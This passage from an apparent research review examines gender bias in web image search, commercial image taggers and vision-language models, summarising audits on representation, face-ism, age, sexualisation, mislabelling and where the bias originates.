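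The study could not tell whether the pictures or the raters caused the difference in ratings, because it used real search results, in which the gender of the person and the quality of the picture vary together. A study could test this with pairs of photographs that have the same clothes, pose and building site, one showing a woman and one a man. If the ratings still differed, the raters would be responsible. The cause matters because a search engine could address bad pictures by ranking better ones higher, but this would do much less about biased viewers.

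### Faces and bodies

The framing of a photograph is easier to measure objectively. Face-ism is the tendency of media to show more of men's faces and more of women's bodies. The usual index divides the height of the head by the height of the visible body, so a tight headshot scores close to 1 and a full-length photograph much lower. Framing matters because people tend to rate someone as more intelligent, ambitious and assertive when their face is more prominent.

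In *Representativeness and face-ism*, Ulloa, Richter and colleagues (2022) compared image search results from Google, Bing, the Chinese engine Baidu and the Russian engine Yandex. On two days in March 2021, 240 automated browsers in London, Ohio and California searched for "person", "woman", "man" and the same three words with "intelligent" in front. The team kept only pictures with exactly one face. Amazon Rekognition labelled perceived gender and measured heads and bodies, and a research assistant checked the pictures for errors.

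The paper reports the gender counts as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. If *p* is women's share of the pictures, the ratio compares the odds of a female face with the odds of a male face:

odds ratio = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [(1 − *p*) / *p*] = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

The number of women per man is therefore the square root of the odds ratio. For "person" on Bing, the odds ratio was 0.228. According to a note in the paper, this means there were four times as many men as women, but the square root is 0.48, so there were about twice as many men. The same conversion gives 30% women for "intelligent person" on Google, which matches the paper's chart.

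Adding "intelligent" to the query "person" lowered women's share of the results from a roughly equal 53% to 30% on Google, from 32% to 28% on Bing and from 68% to 46% on Baidu. On Yandex it rose from 17% to 24%. Ulloa and colleagues suggest that Google had corrected its results only superficially, though they had no evidence from inside the company.

The face-ism results were less consistent. The table gives women's average index minus men's, so a negative number means the pictures of women showed relatively more body. "n.s." marks a gap that is not statistically significant.

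| Engine | "person" | "intelligent person" | "woman" and "man" | "intelligent woman" and "intelligent man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −0.06 | −0.20 | −0.03 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Bing | −0.03 (n.s.) | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Baidu | −0.17 | 0.05 (n.s.) | −0.03 (n.s.) | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| Yandex | 0.08 | 0.01 (n.s.) | 0.05 | 0.03 |

No gap between women and men was consistent across all four search engines. Google and Bing, the two most used worldwide, showed more of women's bodies in six of their eight comparisons and never showed significantly more of men's. Yandex showed more of men's bodies in three of its four comparisons. Adding "intelligent" to the search also had no consistent effect. On Google, it tripled the gap in results for "person" but removed the gap between results for "woman" and "man".

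The largest Google gap, 0.20, is easy to see on a page of results, because men's heads took up over 60% of their visible height and women's a little over 40%. Many of the other gaps are small. The Baidu and Yandex figures are weak evidence of what people in China and Russia see, because the team searched only in English and from British and American servers.

### Women look younger

Age is a useful test of stereotyping because, unlike warmth or power, it has a true value. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, reused the Google images from August 2020 that their earlier audit had used to compare the numbers of women and men. Three people had placed each face in one of seven age groups, from 0–11 to 75 and over.

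In searches that did not mention gender, women looked younger than men by an average of 0.37 of an age group. The groups have different widths, so this gap has no fixed equivalent in years, but it would be about five and a half years between the midpoints of the 25–34 and 35–54 groups. The gap was 0.29 of a group when the searches specified gender, as in "female doctor" and "male doctor", and 0.71 for pictures on Wikipedia.

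Makeup, photo filters or the labellers' own expectations could make women look younger than they are. To rule this out, the researchers used existing collections of dated photographs of celebrities whose birthdays are known. The women were still younger than the men, by 5.35 years in pictures from Google Images, 6.5 years on the film database IMDb and 3.27 years on Wikipedia. These gaps can't be errors of perception, but they partly reflect whom the entertainment industry hires and promotes, so they don't show that Google's ranking favours younger women.

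The comparison with the workforce is more relevant to search. US census data show no clear age difference between working women and men. In sales, women were older than men in every year the researchers examined, but men were older in the Google pictures for sales occupations. The census gave ages by gender for only five broad industries, so nobody yet knows how accurately the pictures for a particular job, such as "accountant", reflect the ages of the women and men who do it.

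Guilbeault and colleagues also report that the age gap is largest in high-status, well-paid occupations. The direction is clear but the relationship is weak, with correlations of 0.08 for status and 0.11 for earnings. Status and pay therefore explain only about 1% of the variation in the gap. (The same paper includes an experiment on how such pictures affect viewers, which is a separate question from what the pictures show.)

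The pattern extends beyond occupations. In the results for real users' searches that Gleason and colleagues collected in August 2022, women and men appeared in roughly equal numbers overall. But people who looked 10 to 30 years old were more likely to look feminine, as were people with the lightest skin, while people who looked 30 to 70 were more likely to look masculine.

An earlier study suggests that search results can stereotype the older women they do show. *Identifying Stereotypes in the Online Perception of Physical Attractiveness* (2016) collected the top 50 Google and Bing images for searches about beautiful and ugly women in up to 42 countries. It found negative stereotypes of older women and of Black women, and positive stereotypes of white women. Counting the women and men in the results would not have revealed these stereotypes, because the queries specified women.

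### Women smile more

Recent election audits have found differences in facial expression between pictures of women and men. Rohrbach and colleagues used Rekognition to detect emotions such as happiness, calm, anger and disgust in the pictures of Swiss candidates from October 2023. Pictures from searches for women showed a disproportionate amount of pleasant emotion, particularly for candidates on the right. The researchers also cite Jungblut and Haim's study of Bing, which found more pleasant emotions in pictures of women running in the 2019 European election and more anger in pictures of men.

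This fits the stereotype of women as warm, but the search engine may have contributed little to the pattern, because it could only return existing photographs of each candidate. If women smile more in their campaign portraits, or if newspapers prefer smiling pictures of them, an engine that picked photographs at random would produce the same pattern.

### Sexualised results

Otterbacher and colleagues' tags provide the clearest sign of sexualisation in mainstream image search. In the UK results for "person", 35% of the photographs of women had a tag from the sexual list, compared with 2% of the photographs of men. A gap that large is unlikely to be an accident, but the 35% figure may overstate sexualisation, since a wedding photograph tagged "love" would count.

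More extreme results came from a search tool for LAION-400M, a large public collection of pictures and captions. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that harmless queries entered in September 2021 returned many pornographic pictures, some showing sexual violence, even when the query had only a weak link to women or femininity. The tool searched by meaning, as vision-language models do, so the results show the risk of using that method on data nobody has cleaned. They don't show what a commercial engine with filters would return.

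In *Searching for (and Finding) Neocolonial Fantasies*, Urman and Makhortykh (2022) audited Google's text results, not its image results. They sent 1,694 queries such as "Norwegian girls" and "Muslim women" in the summer of 2020. The results sexualised women more than men, and women from the global South and East more than women from the global North. Over 90% of the sponsored results led to dating or "mail-order bride" sites.

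Later evidence on ordinary image searches is scarce, partly for ethical reasons. Gleason and colleagues had a suitable sample of real queries, and their software flagged 15% of the open-ended queries about people as returning sexual content. They considered these results important to audit but removed them before labelling so that crowd workers would not have to see them.

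## Do image taggers describe women and men differently?

Image taggers have tended to describe women by their looks and men by their jobs, even in portraits of people who all hold the same job. The best evidence comes from an audit of Google Cloud Vision with pictures of US politicians, which also found that the tagger missed women more often than men. Google has since revised the service, and newer vision-language models can write whole sentences about a picture. In one recent test of six such models, captions got gender right about as often for women as for men. But other tests from 2024 and 2026 found stereotyped descriptions and a tendency to guess "male" when a picture doesn't show gender.

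### Portraits and tweets from Congress

Schwemmer and colleagues used official portraits of members of the 115th Congress because the pictures of women and men differed little, so differences in the labels would probably come from the tagger. Almost all the portraits show one person in business clothes, facing the camera in front of a plain background. Unlike the cropped faces in many laboratory collections, they also include the hair, clothes and jewellery that people use to judge gender in everyday life.

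The team's other collection was much more varied. It held 198,170 images that the same politicians posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018. Paid crowd workers checked a sample of 9,250, weighted toward images with rare labels and images from underrepresented groups of politicians. Each worker saw 30 images with five possible labels apiece. Google had given some of these labels to the image itself, and the rest were decoys it had given to other images. The workers ticked every label that applied and recorded whether they saw any men, women or children. At least three people judged each image.

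They mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the decoys, and more of them agreed with labels that had higher confidence scores. The team tested only labels with a score of at least 0.75, so labels with lower scores may be less reliable. Still, a developer who checked only whether the labels were true would have concluded that the tagger worked well.

### The women the tagger missed

A tagger's labels can be nearly all correct and still leave out much of what is in a picture. At the time of the audit, Cloud Vision could also detect people and label them as men or women, a feature Google later removed. Schwemmer and colleagues compared these detections with each politician's known gender for the portraits, and with the crowd workers' answers for the tweets.

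| Pictures | Women detected | Men detected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official portraits | 75.5% | 85.8% | 10.3 |
| Images from Twitter | 25.8% | 45.3% | 19.5 |

Nearly all the errors were omissions. In the Twitter sample, the tagger reported a woman that people did not see about 1% of the time, and a man that people did not see 2.3% of the time. For the portraits, the figures were close to 0% and 1.8%. Since each portrait shows a single person, the low rate of false reports of men suggests that the tagger seldom labeled a congresswoman as a man and mostly failed to report her at all.

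These omissions can badly distort a count. If a set of pictures shows 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a tagger with the Twitter detection rates would find 258 women and 453 men. A researcher would report that 36% of the people were women instead of 50%. These rates may not hold for all the politicians' tweets, because the sample favoured unusual images. But even the portrait rates would make an equal split look like 47% women. That error of about three points is nearly as large as the smallest gap that audits of occupation searches found between image results and the workforce.

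### Why correct labels can be biased

Schwemmer and colleagues call their standard for bias in content conditional demographic parity: women and men whose pictures show the same things should receive a label equally often. Hair provides a good test because the researchers could count it. In 2% of the women's portraits, a hat hid the hair. Of the men, 3% were completely bald and another 7% had hair only at the sides. If the partly bald men count as having no hair, which is the assumption most favourable to the tagger, then:

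women with visible hair / men with visible hair = 98% / 90% ≈ 1.1

An unbiased tagger would therefore have returned "hairstyle" about 1.1 times as often for women as for men. Cloud Vision returned it for more than half of the women and hardly any of the men. At the unbiased ratio, it would have given the label to at least 46% of the men. "Black hair" and "brown hair" followed the same pattern. Cloud Vision never returned "short hair", though the label would have fit most of the congressmen.

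The label "hairstyle" can be correct for a particular woman even when the tagging is biased. Asking people whether each label is correct therefore can't reveal the bias, because they would also need to consider which labels are missing.

The same tendency showed up across whole categories of labels. Three of the researchers sorted the portrait labels by type, and a regression estimated how many of each type a woman or man would receive, adjusting for race, age and party. The estimates for physical traits were 5.3 labels for women and 1.8 for men, and for occupation they were 3 for women and 4.7 for men. Men also received more labels about clothing than women did, so the tagger described men by their appearance too.

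Everyone in the portraits had the same occupation, but Cloud Vision's occupation labels differed by gender. The only one it gave more often to women was "television presenter", while it gave "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer" more often to men. These labels were clearly guesses, since a portrait in a suit doesn't show what someone does for a living. Cloud Vision also labelled some adult women "girl", which is hard to defend as correct, while it labelled men "gentleman".

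The gap was even larger for smiling, the label that Schwemmer and colleagues consider too ambiguous to use as evidence. Cloud Vision labelled more than 90% of the women and fewer than 25% of the men as smiling, while one researcher counted 91% of the women and 86% of the men as smiling.

Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers had similar biases when the team gave them the same portraits. Amazon Rekognition returned "attorney" and "executive" for men, and "teen", "girl" and "kid" for women, although nobody in Congress was younger than 34. Microsoft's tagger returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits of women that contained neither. Labels like these are wrong, so an accuracy check would catch them.

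### How biased labels mislead researchers

Political scientists use taggers because no research team can look through 198,170 pictures by hand. In the Twitter collection, about 5% of congresswomen's images had the label "girl", compared with 1.5% of congressmen's. This could mean that women in Congress post more pictures of girls, perhaps because they campaign more on education or childcare.

But the portraits show that the tagger also labels grown women "girl". If a third of a congresswoman's pictures show her and the tagger labels a tenth of those "girl", the label would appear on 3.3% of her pictures even if none showed a child. That is close to the whole 3.5-point difference. Schwemmer and colleagues concluded that Google's labels were too biased to be useful for studying how women and men in Congress communicate through pictures. They didn't measure how much of each difference the tagger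 caused, so some of the differences may be real.

Researchers still use machine labels this way, now often from vision-language models. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Google Images search for 39,956 terms that returned 11.3 million pictures. The researchers used Llama 3.2 Vision to classify all the pictures. It detected 1.2 million faces and labelled 67.3% of them male. The accuracy of that figure depends on the model's errors. If the real share were 60%, a model that mistook 18% of the women for men and made no mistakes about men would label 67.2% of the faces male.

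High overall accuracy doesn't rule out such errors. Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026), in *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on Instagram pictures from the 2021 German election campaign. In Instagram stories, it scored 0.89 out of 1 at recognising the leading candidates and 0.86 at counting people, better than the older tools they tried, including Google Cloud Vision. These scores combine false reports and omissions across all the pictures, so they can be high even if most of the people missed are women.

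### Six taggers, one grey T-shirt

Even official portraits differ in clothes, hats and flags. In *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms*, Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues (2019) used more controlled photographs, which psychologists had made for research on stereotypes. The 597 photographs show 307 women and 290 men from four racial groups, all aged 18 to 40, in the same grey T-shirt and a neutral pose. The team sent every photograph to six commercial taggers.

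They counted a person as tagged female if the tagger returned more feminine than masculine words, and as tagged male if it returned more masculine ones. The remaining people received either no gendered words or equal numbers of feminine and masculine ones.

| Tagger | Women tagged female | Men tagged male |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 87% | 23% |
| Clarifai | 41% | 100% |
| Google | 3% | 50% |
| IBM | 40% | 41% |
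| Imagga | 0.3% | 98% |
| Microsoft | 4% | 98% |

Four of the six taggers did much better on men, IBM's did equally badly on both, and Amazon's did much better on women. The low figures also have different causes. Google's tagger usually left gender out, while Imagga's tagged about 180 of the 307 women as men and returned "beard" for two of the three women whose results the paper prints in full. Microsoft's tagged about 150 as men and returned "necktie" for all three of those women, though they wore T-shirts. A finding about how one company's tagger identifies women therefore may not hold for another's.

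The gender difference was more consistent in tags about attractiveness. Google's tagger had one such tag, "beauty", and used it on 32 pictures, all of women. Clarifai's tagger used such tags on 72% of the pictures and Imagga's on 98%, and both gave women more of them. Gender accounted for 44% of the variation in how heavily Clarifai's tagger used these tags and 13% for Imagga's. Clarifai's tagger used "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women.

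Clarifai's tagger was also the only one with character tags, and it used them more for men. It returned "intelligence" for 55 people, 53 of them men. The overall difference is harder to interpret because Kyriakou and colleagues counted "masculinity" as a character tag, along with neutral or unflattering tags such as "casual" and "strange". The occupation tags did not follow the pattern found for members of Congress. Clarifai's were unrelated to gender, and the clearest result for IBM's was that Black men received very few. The results may differ from those for Congress because a T-shirt reveals much less about a person's occupation than a suit does.

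These results make it harder to trust the large gap in sexual tags that Otterbacher and colleagues found between Bing's pictures of women and men. Those tags came from Clarifai, whose tagger called only women "sexy" when everyone had the same clothes and pose, so some of the gap could have come from the tagger and not from the pictures Bing chose.

*Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in a different set of 400 photographs. Half showed people with Down syndrome, and each half had equal numbers of women and men. Clarifai's tagger gave the women 316 labels about looks and the men 135, while labels about education went mostly to men. Makeup and styling could explain part of the gap, since the photographs came from the web, but Clarifai's tagger produced a similar gap on the T-shirt portraits, which didn't have such differences.

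### People whom two categories can't describe

*How Computers See Gender*, by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, used people's descriptions of themselves, whereas the comparisons so far have been between women and men as observers perceive them. The researchers collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags their owners had added: #woman, #man, #transwoman, #transman, #agender, #genderqueer and #nonbinary. They then ran the photographs through face classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft, which assign each face to one of two genders.

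On average, the classifiers were right for 98.3% of the pictures tagged #woman and 97.6% of those tagged #man, but only 87.3% for #transwoman and 70.5% for #transman. Accuracy for #transman ranged from 61.7% (Amazon) to 76% (Clarifai). For the other three hashtags it was 0%, because the classifiers could not output a correct answer. The groups overlap somewhat because a trans man may just use #man, but this would probably make the measured differences smaller.

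The high accuracy for #woman and #man doesn't necessarily conflict with the poor results from the T-shirt portraits, because a face classifier and a tagger are separate products even when one company sells both. For one picture, Amazon's classifier labeled the person female with 99% confidence, while its tagger gave the label "female" with only 61% confidence. Several of the search audits relied on Amazon's face classifier, so the weakness with trans and non-binary people affects their counts, but the tagger's tendency to mislabel men does not.

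Taggers don't have to choose one gender, so they can return contradictory labels. Microsoft's tagger described a woman in a red dress as "woman", "girl", "lady" and "man". Scheuerman and colleagues read the labels for 100 pictures per hashtag and noticed that feminine labels often added a gender marker to an otherwise neutral word, as in "actress", "starlet" or "women's shorts". Masculine versions such as IBM's "muscle man" were rare. The team didn't count how often each label appeared, so these findings describe the vocabulary rather than measured rates.

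The two categories are still in use. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), three vision-language models labelled people in a huge collection of web images as "male", "female", "mixed" (for pictures showing both men and women) or "unclear". The instructions were to answer only if sure, which is an improvement on forcing a choice. But a non-binary person could still only receive a wrong label or "unclear".

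### What kind of harm is it?

Calling all of this "bias" hides differences that matter when someone tries to fix it. Katzman and colleagues distinguish four ways a tagger can harm the standing of a whole group:

- **Reifying** a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed. A face classifier with two genders does this however accurate it is, because it assumes that appearance settles the matter.
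- **Stereotyping** means spreading overgeneralised beliefs that keep a group in a lower position. Some taggers have labelled female doctors "nurse". Katzman and colleagues also count the appearance and occupation labels from the Congress audit, even where each label is correct.
- **Demeaning** means suggesting that a group deserves less respect. A slur does this openly. "Girl" for a congresswoman arguably does it more quietly.
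- **Erasing** means failing to recognise a group, or the things that matter to its identity. A tagger that returns "people", "walking" and "street" for a march of suffragettes is accurate, but it leaves out that these are women protesting about their treatment as women.

They add that a tagger can harm individuals by denying them the chance to say who they are. For example, Microsoft's tagger labelled a trans man in eyeliner and red lipstick "woman". When this happens systematically, it can also lead to any of the four group harms.

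Unequal tagging rates can indicate different harms for different groups, so an auditor needs to explain the harm as well as report the rates. Clarifai's tagger gave women more attractiveness tags than men, which stereotypes women as people whose looks matter most. It gave Black people fewer of these tags than people of other racial groups, which could demean them by implying that they are less attractive.

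Remedies can also conflict. Removing gender labels avoids reifying gender, but it can erase women from a description where their gender matters. Katzman and colleagues suggest that the right balance depends on how the tagger is used. A social media company might reasonably drop a risky label, while the developers of a tool for blind users might decide that leaving information out is worse than sometimes getting it wrong.

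### Descriptions by vision-language models

Researchers can ask a vision-language model any question about a picture, so they can test it in more ways than a tagger with a fixed vocabulary. Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used 171,000 synthetic pictures in matched sets. Each set shows the same occupation in nearly the same scene and varies only the person's apparent race, gender or body. They prompted five open models, and GPT-4o on a smaller scale, with requests such as listing five keywords about the person. Then they looked for words that appeared unusually often for one group.

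Most of the descriptions were neutral, but the exceptions followed familiar stereotypes. Open models used "curvy", "busty" and "sassy" disproportionately for Black women, and "rapper", "basketball" and "jail" for Black men. GPT-4o's list for Black women began with "braids", "afro" and "curly", while its list for Black men included "athlete", "mechanic" and "laborer". This resembles the contrast between looks and jobs in the Congress portraits. However, the lists don't measure how common the contrast is, because they include only words that were both unusually frequent for a group and potentially stereotypical. GPT-4o judged which words were potentially stereotypical, and people who checked its choices confirmed 82% of them.

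When Howard and colleagues asked the models to rate each person's job performance from 1 to 10, the models gave similar scores to women and men of the same body type. They gave lower scores to obese people of both genders. A test that used only these ratings would have found almost no gender bias, even though the models described women and men differently.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia, 2026) shows how much a result can depend on the task. The researchers gave six open models photographs with equal numbers of women and men and checked whether each caption used the wrong gender. They also tested pronouns. For example, they showed a model a doctor with a stethoscope and the words "The doctor and", then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. A harder version showed the doctor with a patient.

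The table gives the error rate for men minus the error rate for women in percentage points, so a negative number means more mistakes about women.

| Model | Captions | Pronouns, one person | Pronouns, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | −2.9 | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | 13.0 | 35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −4.4 | −3.4 |
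| Qwen3-VL | 0.2 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

The caption gaps are tiny compared with the 10 and 20 points by which Cloud Vision missed more women than men, but the two tests measure different things. Xiang and colleagues counted a caption as correct if it said "a person", so a model could score well by not mentioning gender. The pronoun test removed that option, and two of the six models then had very large gaps in opposite directions. Some of the smaller gaps mean little because the one-person test used only 69 pictures of each gender, and Idefics3's gap is a difference of one picture.

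Examples in the prompt could reverse the direction of the gap. When Xiang and colleagues showed MiniCPM-o eight sample pictures of women before the one-person test, its gap went from 27.5 points against women to 27.2 points against men. An audit that tests a model without examples may therefore not predict how the model behaves in a product whose developers have added examples to the prompt.

Many photographs show people from behind or in protective clothing, so it also matters how models describe people whose gender isn't visible. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations, and a human reviewer removed any with visible signs of gender. When asked what the person was doing, three of the four open models they tested almost always used neutral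 words. The fourth, LLaVA, called 57% of the cleaners men, although 86% of US cleaners are women.

When prompted to choose between male and female, all four models chose "male" far more often. They labelled 100% of the firefighters male, but also 88% to 97% of the hairdressers and 72% to 97% of the babysitters, even though 92% of hairdressers in the United States are female. Three of the models labelled most nurses female, and makeup artists were the only group that all four consistently labelled female. The models seem to have defaulted to "male" rather than followed job stereotypes, which would have led them to label more hairdressers and babysitters female. The pictures may have contributed, because an image generator made them and a faceless figure can still have a masculine build that a human checker overlooks.

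The models had gender associations even when their wording was neutral. Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared the vectors that the models compute for small patches of each picture with the vectors for words such as "father" and "mother". For babysitters, the patch vectors were often closer to the female words even when the model answered "male". Male associations grew stronger through the models' layers towards the output, while female ones peaked partway through and then faded. Changing a figure's clothes from blue to pink also weakened the male association. These associations could affect image search directly, because a search engine can rank pictures by their vectors without the model describing them in words.

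## Where does the bias come from?

Gender bias can enter at every step: when photographers and publishers choose whom to show, when people caption the pictures, when models learn from the pictures and captions, and when search engines rank the results. The evidence is strongest for what models learn. In one huge collection of web pictures, how often a word appears with women and with men predicts most of the variation in a model's gender associations. Evidence is weakest for ranking and clicks, because search companies hold the data.

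### Unequal countries and male search results

Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022), in *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, compared countries' gender inequality with the share of men in their image search results. In August 2021, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis searched Google Images for "person" in 37 countries, using each country's main language and a local internet address, and counted the women and men in the first 100 results. The researchers measured inequality with a World Economic Forum index that covers work, education, health and politics.

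More unequal countries tended to have a higher share of men in their results. The standardised coefficient was 0.47, so a country one standard deviation more unequal had a male share 0.47 standard deviations higher on average. A second round in November 2021 covered 52 countries and gave a coefficient of 0.50. Squaring these coefficients shows that inequality accounts for 22% of the variation between countries in the first round and 25% in the second. Men made up about 90% of the people in the results in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium.

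The correlation held up in both rounds, but it doesn't show that inequality causes the male results. Unequal countries also differ from more equal ones in wealth, in how many people publish online and in how much of the web is in their language. The main analysis adjusted for only one other factor, the percentage of women in the population. Countries that share a language also draw on many of the same web pages, so the 52 countries amount to fewer than 52 independent cases. The images could also be partly a cause of the inequality, a possibility the same authors explore in experiments on hiring choices.

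Even if inequality is the cause, the correlation can't show where it acts. The result would be the same if newspapers printed more pictures of men, website owners captioned them differently, Google ranked them higher, or users clicked on them more. Guilbeault and colleagues got similar results when they searched for English words from six cities around the world. Vlasceanu and Amodio changed the language along with the location, so the supply of pages in each language may matter more than where the user is. But the two teams searched for different words, so this is only a guess.

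### Who is in the pictures, and what people write about them

The supply of pictures is skewed toward men before any search engine ranks it. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* reports that about 42% of the people detected in that collection are men and 35% are women, with the rest unclear or mixed. The skew is larger in smaller collections that researchers use to train and test vision models. Among pictures with a gender label, 69% in COCO and 63% in OpenImages are labeled male. These counts don't show whether photographers take fewer pictures of women or publishers select fewer.

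Captions are also selective. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22% of images on the home pages of the million most popular websites have no alt text, and that many site owners write alt text to attract search traffic rather than to describe the picture. People also tend to mention what surprises them. A caption writer may specify "male nurse" but call a woman just "nurse", so "nurse" on its own appears mostly with pictures of women.

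In *Social B(eye)as*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2019) studied how people describe others when the pictures are all alike. They showed crowdworkers the 597 grey T-shirt portraits that they had also sent to six taggers. At least three workers in the United States and three in India gave ten words or short phrases for each portrait. For one young woman, the American workers' answers included "pretty girl", "pleasant face" and "full lips", and the Indian workers' included "beautiful". Microsoft's tagger returned "donut", Clarifai's "cute" and "pretty", and Imagga's "attractive" and "sexy".

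So people comment on a woman's looks even when asked to describe the content of a picture, and a model trained on such descriptions could learn to do the same. But the instructions may have encouraged this, because their sample answer for a picture of a man and a camel included "love" and "traveler". These workers also didn't label the taggers' training data, so the resemblance is not evidence that the taggers learned from people like them.

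The dataset also suggests that developers influence which tags appear. The American workers used 1,567 different tags and the Indian workers 1,626, while each tagger used between 32 (Amazon) and 95 (Clarifai). The workers used dozens of tags for race and ethnicity, but the six taggers used only one between them. Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers never returned opinions, character traits, emotions or occupations for these portraits, but Clarifai's returned at least one such tag for every portrait. A company can therefore keep "pretty" out of its tagger's output, even if the people who labelled its training pictures used the word.

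### Gender cues outside the person

A model can infer gender from much more than faces and clothes. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to tell pictures labelled female from pictures labelled male, with different parts of the pictures hidden in some tests. Their score is the chance that a classifier rates a random female-labelled picture as more female than a random male-labelled one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The table gives the results for COCO.

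| What the classifier could use | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4% |
| A list of the objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| The background, with a rectangle over the person | 70.8% |
| The positions of the person's joints | 64.8% |
| The average red, green and blue of the picture | 58.0% |

Even an image's average colour, expressed as three numbers, carries some information about whether the person in it is labelled male or female. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many pictures of men show grassy sports fields, while many pictures of women are close-ups. Skateboards and ties were among the objects that best predicted a male label, and handbags and hair driers were among those that best predicted a female one.

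This makes hiding the people in training pictures a much less promising remedy. Meister and colleagues examined an existing method that automatically deletes gender cues, and found that 77% of the pixels it deleted were in the background. They show only that the cues are available, not that any commercial tagger uses them, and they make no causal claim.

### The same people in a garage and a wedding shop

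To test whether taggers use such cues, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020), in *To "See" is to Stereotype*, changed only the backgrounds of pictures of people. They chose eight pictures of empty places, four stereotypically feminine and four stereotypically masculine, and fifty crowdworkers rated each place from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The researchers then cut the 597 people out of their white backgrounds and pasted each person into every place, making 4,776 new pictures. In December 2019 they sent these and the originals to taggers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM, Imagga and Microsoft. As in the team's T-shirt audit, they inferred the tagged gender from the balance of feminine and masculine words.

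Clarifai's tagger tagged 128 of the 597 people as women on the plain background, 370 in the wedding dress shop and 17 in the mechanic's garage. The same people appeared each time, and 307 of them were women, so the background must have caused the change. This is the best causal evidence for any step in the chain, although it comes from artificial pictures and only one example of each place. The wedding shop figure may also be inflated, because a tag like "bride" could describe the dresses on the rack and still count as a feminine word.

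The other taggers behaved differently. Amazon's tagger labeled 208 people as men and none as women in the garage, compared with 67 men and 329 women on the plain background. But it also labeled only nine people as women in the wedding shop. IBM's tagger mostly stopped giving gender tags when the plain background was replaced, and Imagga's labeled almost nobody as a woman on any background.

### Does accuracy require stereotyping?

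Only Amazon's and Clarifai's taggers recognised both places and gender with any consistency, and Barlas and colleagues judged Clarifai's better at recognising gender. Clarifai's tagger also most resembled human stereotyping. Psychologists have found that people use more abstract, interpretive words for someone who fits their expectations and more concrete words for someone who doesn't. Similarly, in the wedding shop, Clarifai's tagger gave women more abstract tags and fewer concrete tags than it gave men. Barlas and colleagues concluded that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

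Their own figures give only limited support for this. The table shows Clarifai's F1 scores, which penalise both missed people and false labels. A perfect score is 1. The last column is the simple average of the scores for women and men.

| Place | Crowd rating | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain background | – | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Wedding dress shop | 0 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
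| Baby nursery | 4 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Home kitchen | 4 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Kindergarten classroom | 5 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| University classroom | 5 | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Professional kitchen | 7 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Sports bar | 7 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Mechanic's garage | 9 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.47 |

The wedding shop raised the tagger's score for women and lowered its score for men by about as much, and the garage lowered both. If stereotyping made the tagger more accurate, these places, the most gendered, should have helped most. The average score was highest in the sports bar, which the crowd considered masculine but where the tagger recognised women as well as in the wedding shop. The ranking of the taggers also depends on the test. On the plain background, Amazon's tagger scored 0.84 for women, well above Clarifai's 0.59, but only 0.37 for men.

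Outside the experiment, women and men don't appear equally often in every place, so relying on stereotypes could still make a tagger more accurate on average while making it less accurate for people who defy them. If 95% of the people in garage photographs are men, a tagger that always answers "man" there will be right 95% of the time and wrong about every woman.

Models with better general performance don't always have stronger stereotypes either. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely 131 versions of CLIP, a widely copied vision-language model from OpenAI, associated women and men with pleasant things. People commonly associate pleasant things more with women than with men, and in two kinds of test the better-performing versions tended to do this less (correlations of −0.51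 and −0.27). These results are about pleasantness, so they don't show how performance relates to stereotypes about social roles such as jobs.

### How a neutral word acquires a gender

CLIP learns from captioned pictures. Training raises the cosine similarity between each picture and its own caption and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Pictures captioned "nurse" tend to show uniforms and hospital wards, and most also show women. Training does not distinguish the uniform, which is part of the word's meaning, from the person's gender, so the vector for "nurse" moves toward both.

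Consider two pictures of nurses that differ only in gender. Let *c* be the part of their vectors that they share and *g* the part that separates them, so that the woman's picture is *c* + *g* and the man's is *c* − *g*. If all vectors have length 1, the difference between their similarities to the query *q* is:

*q* · (*c* + *g*) − *q* · (*c* − *g*) = 2(*q* · *g*)

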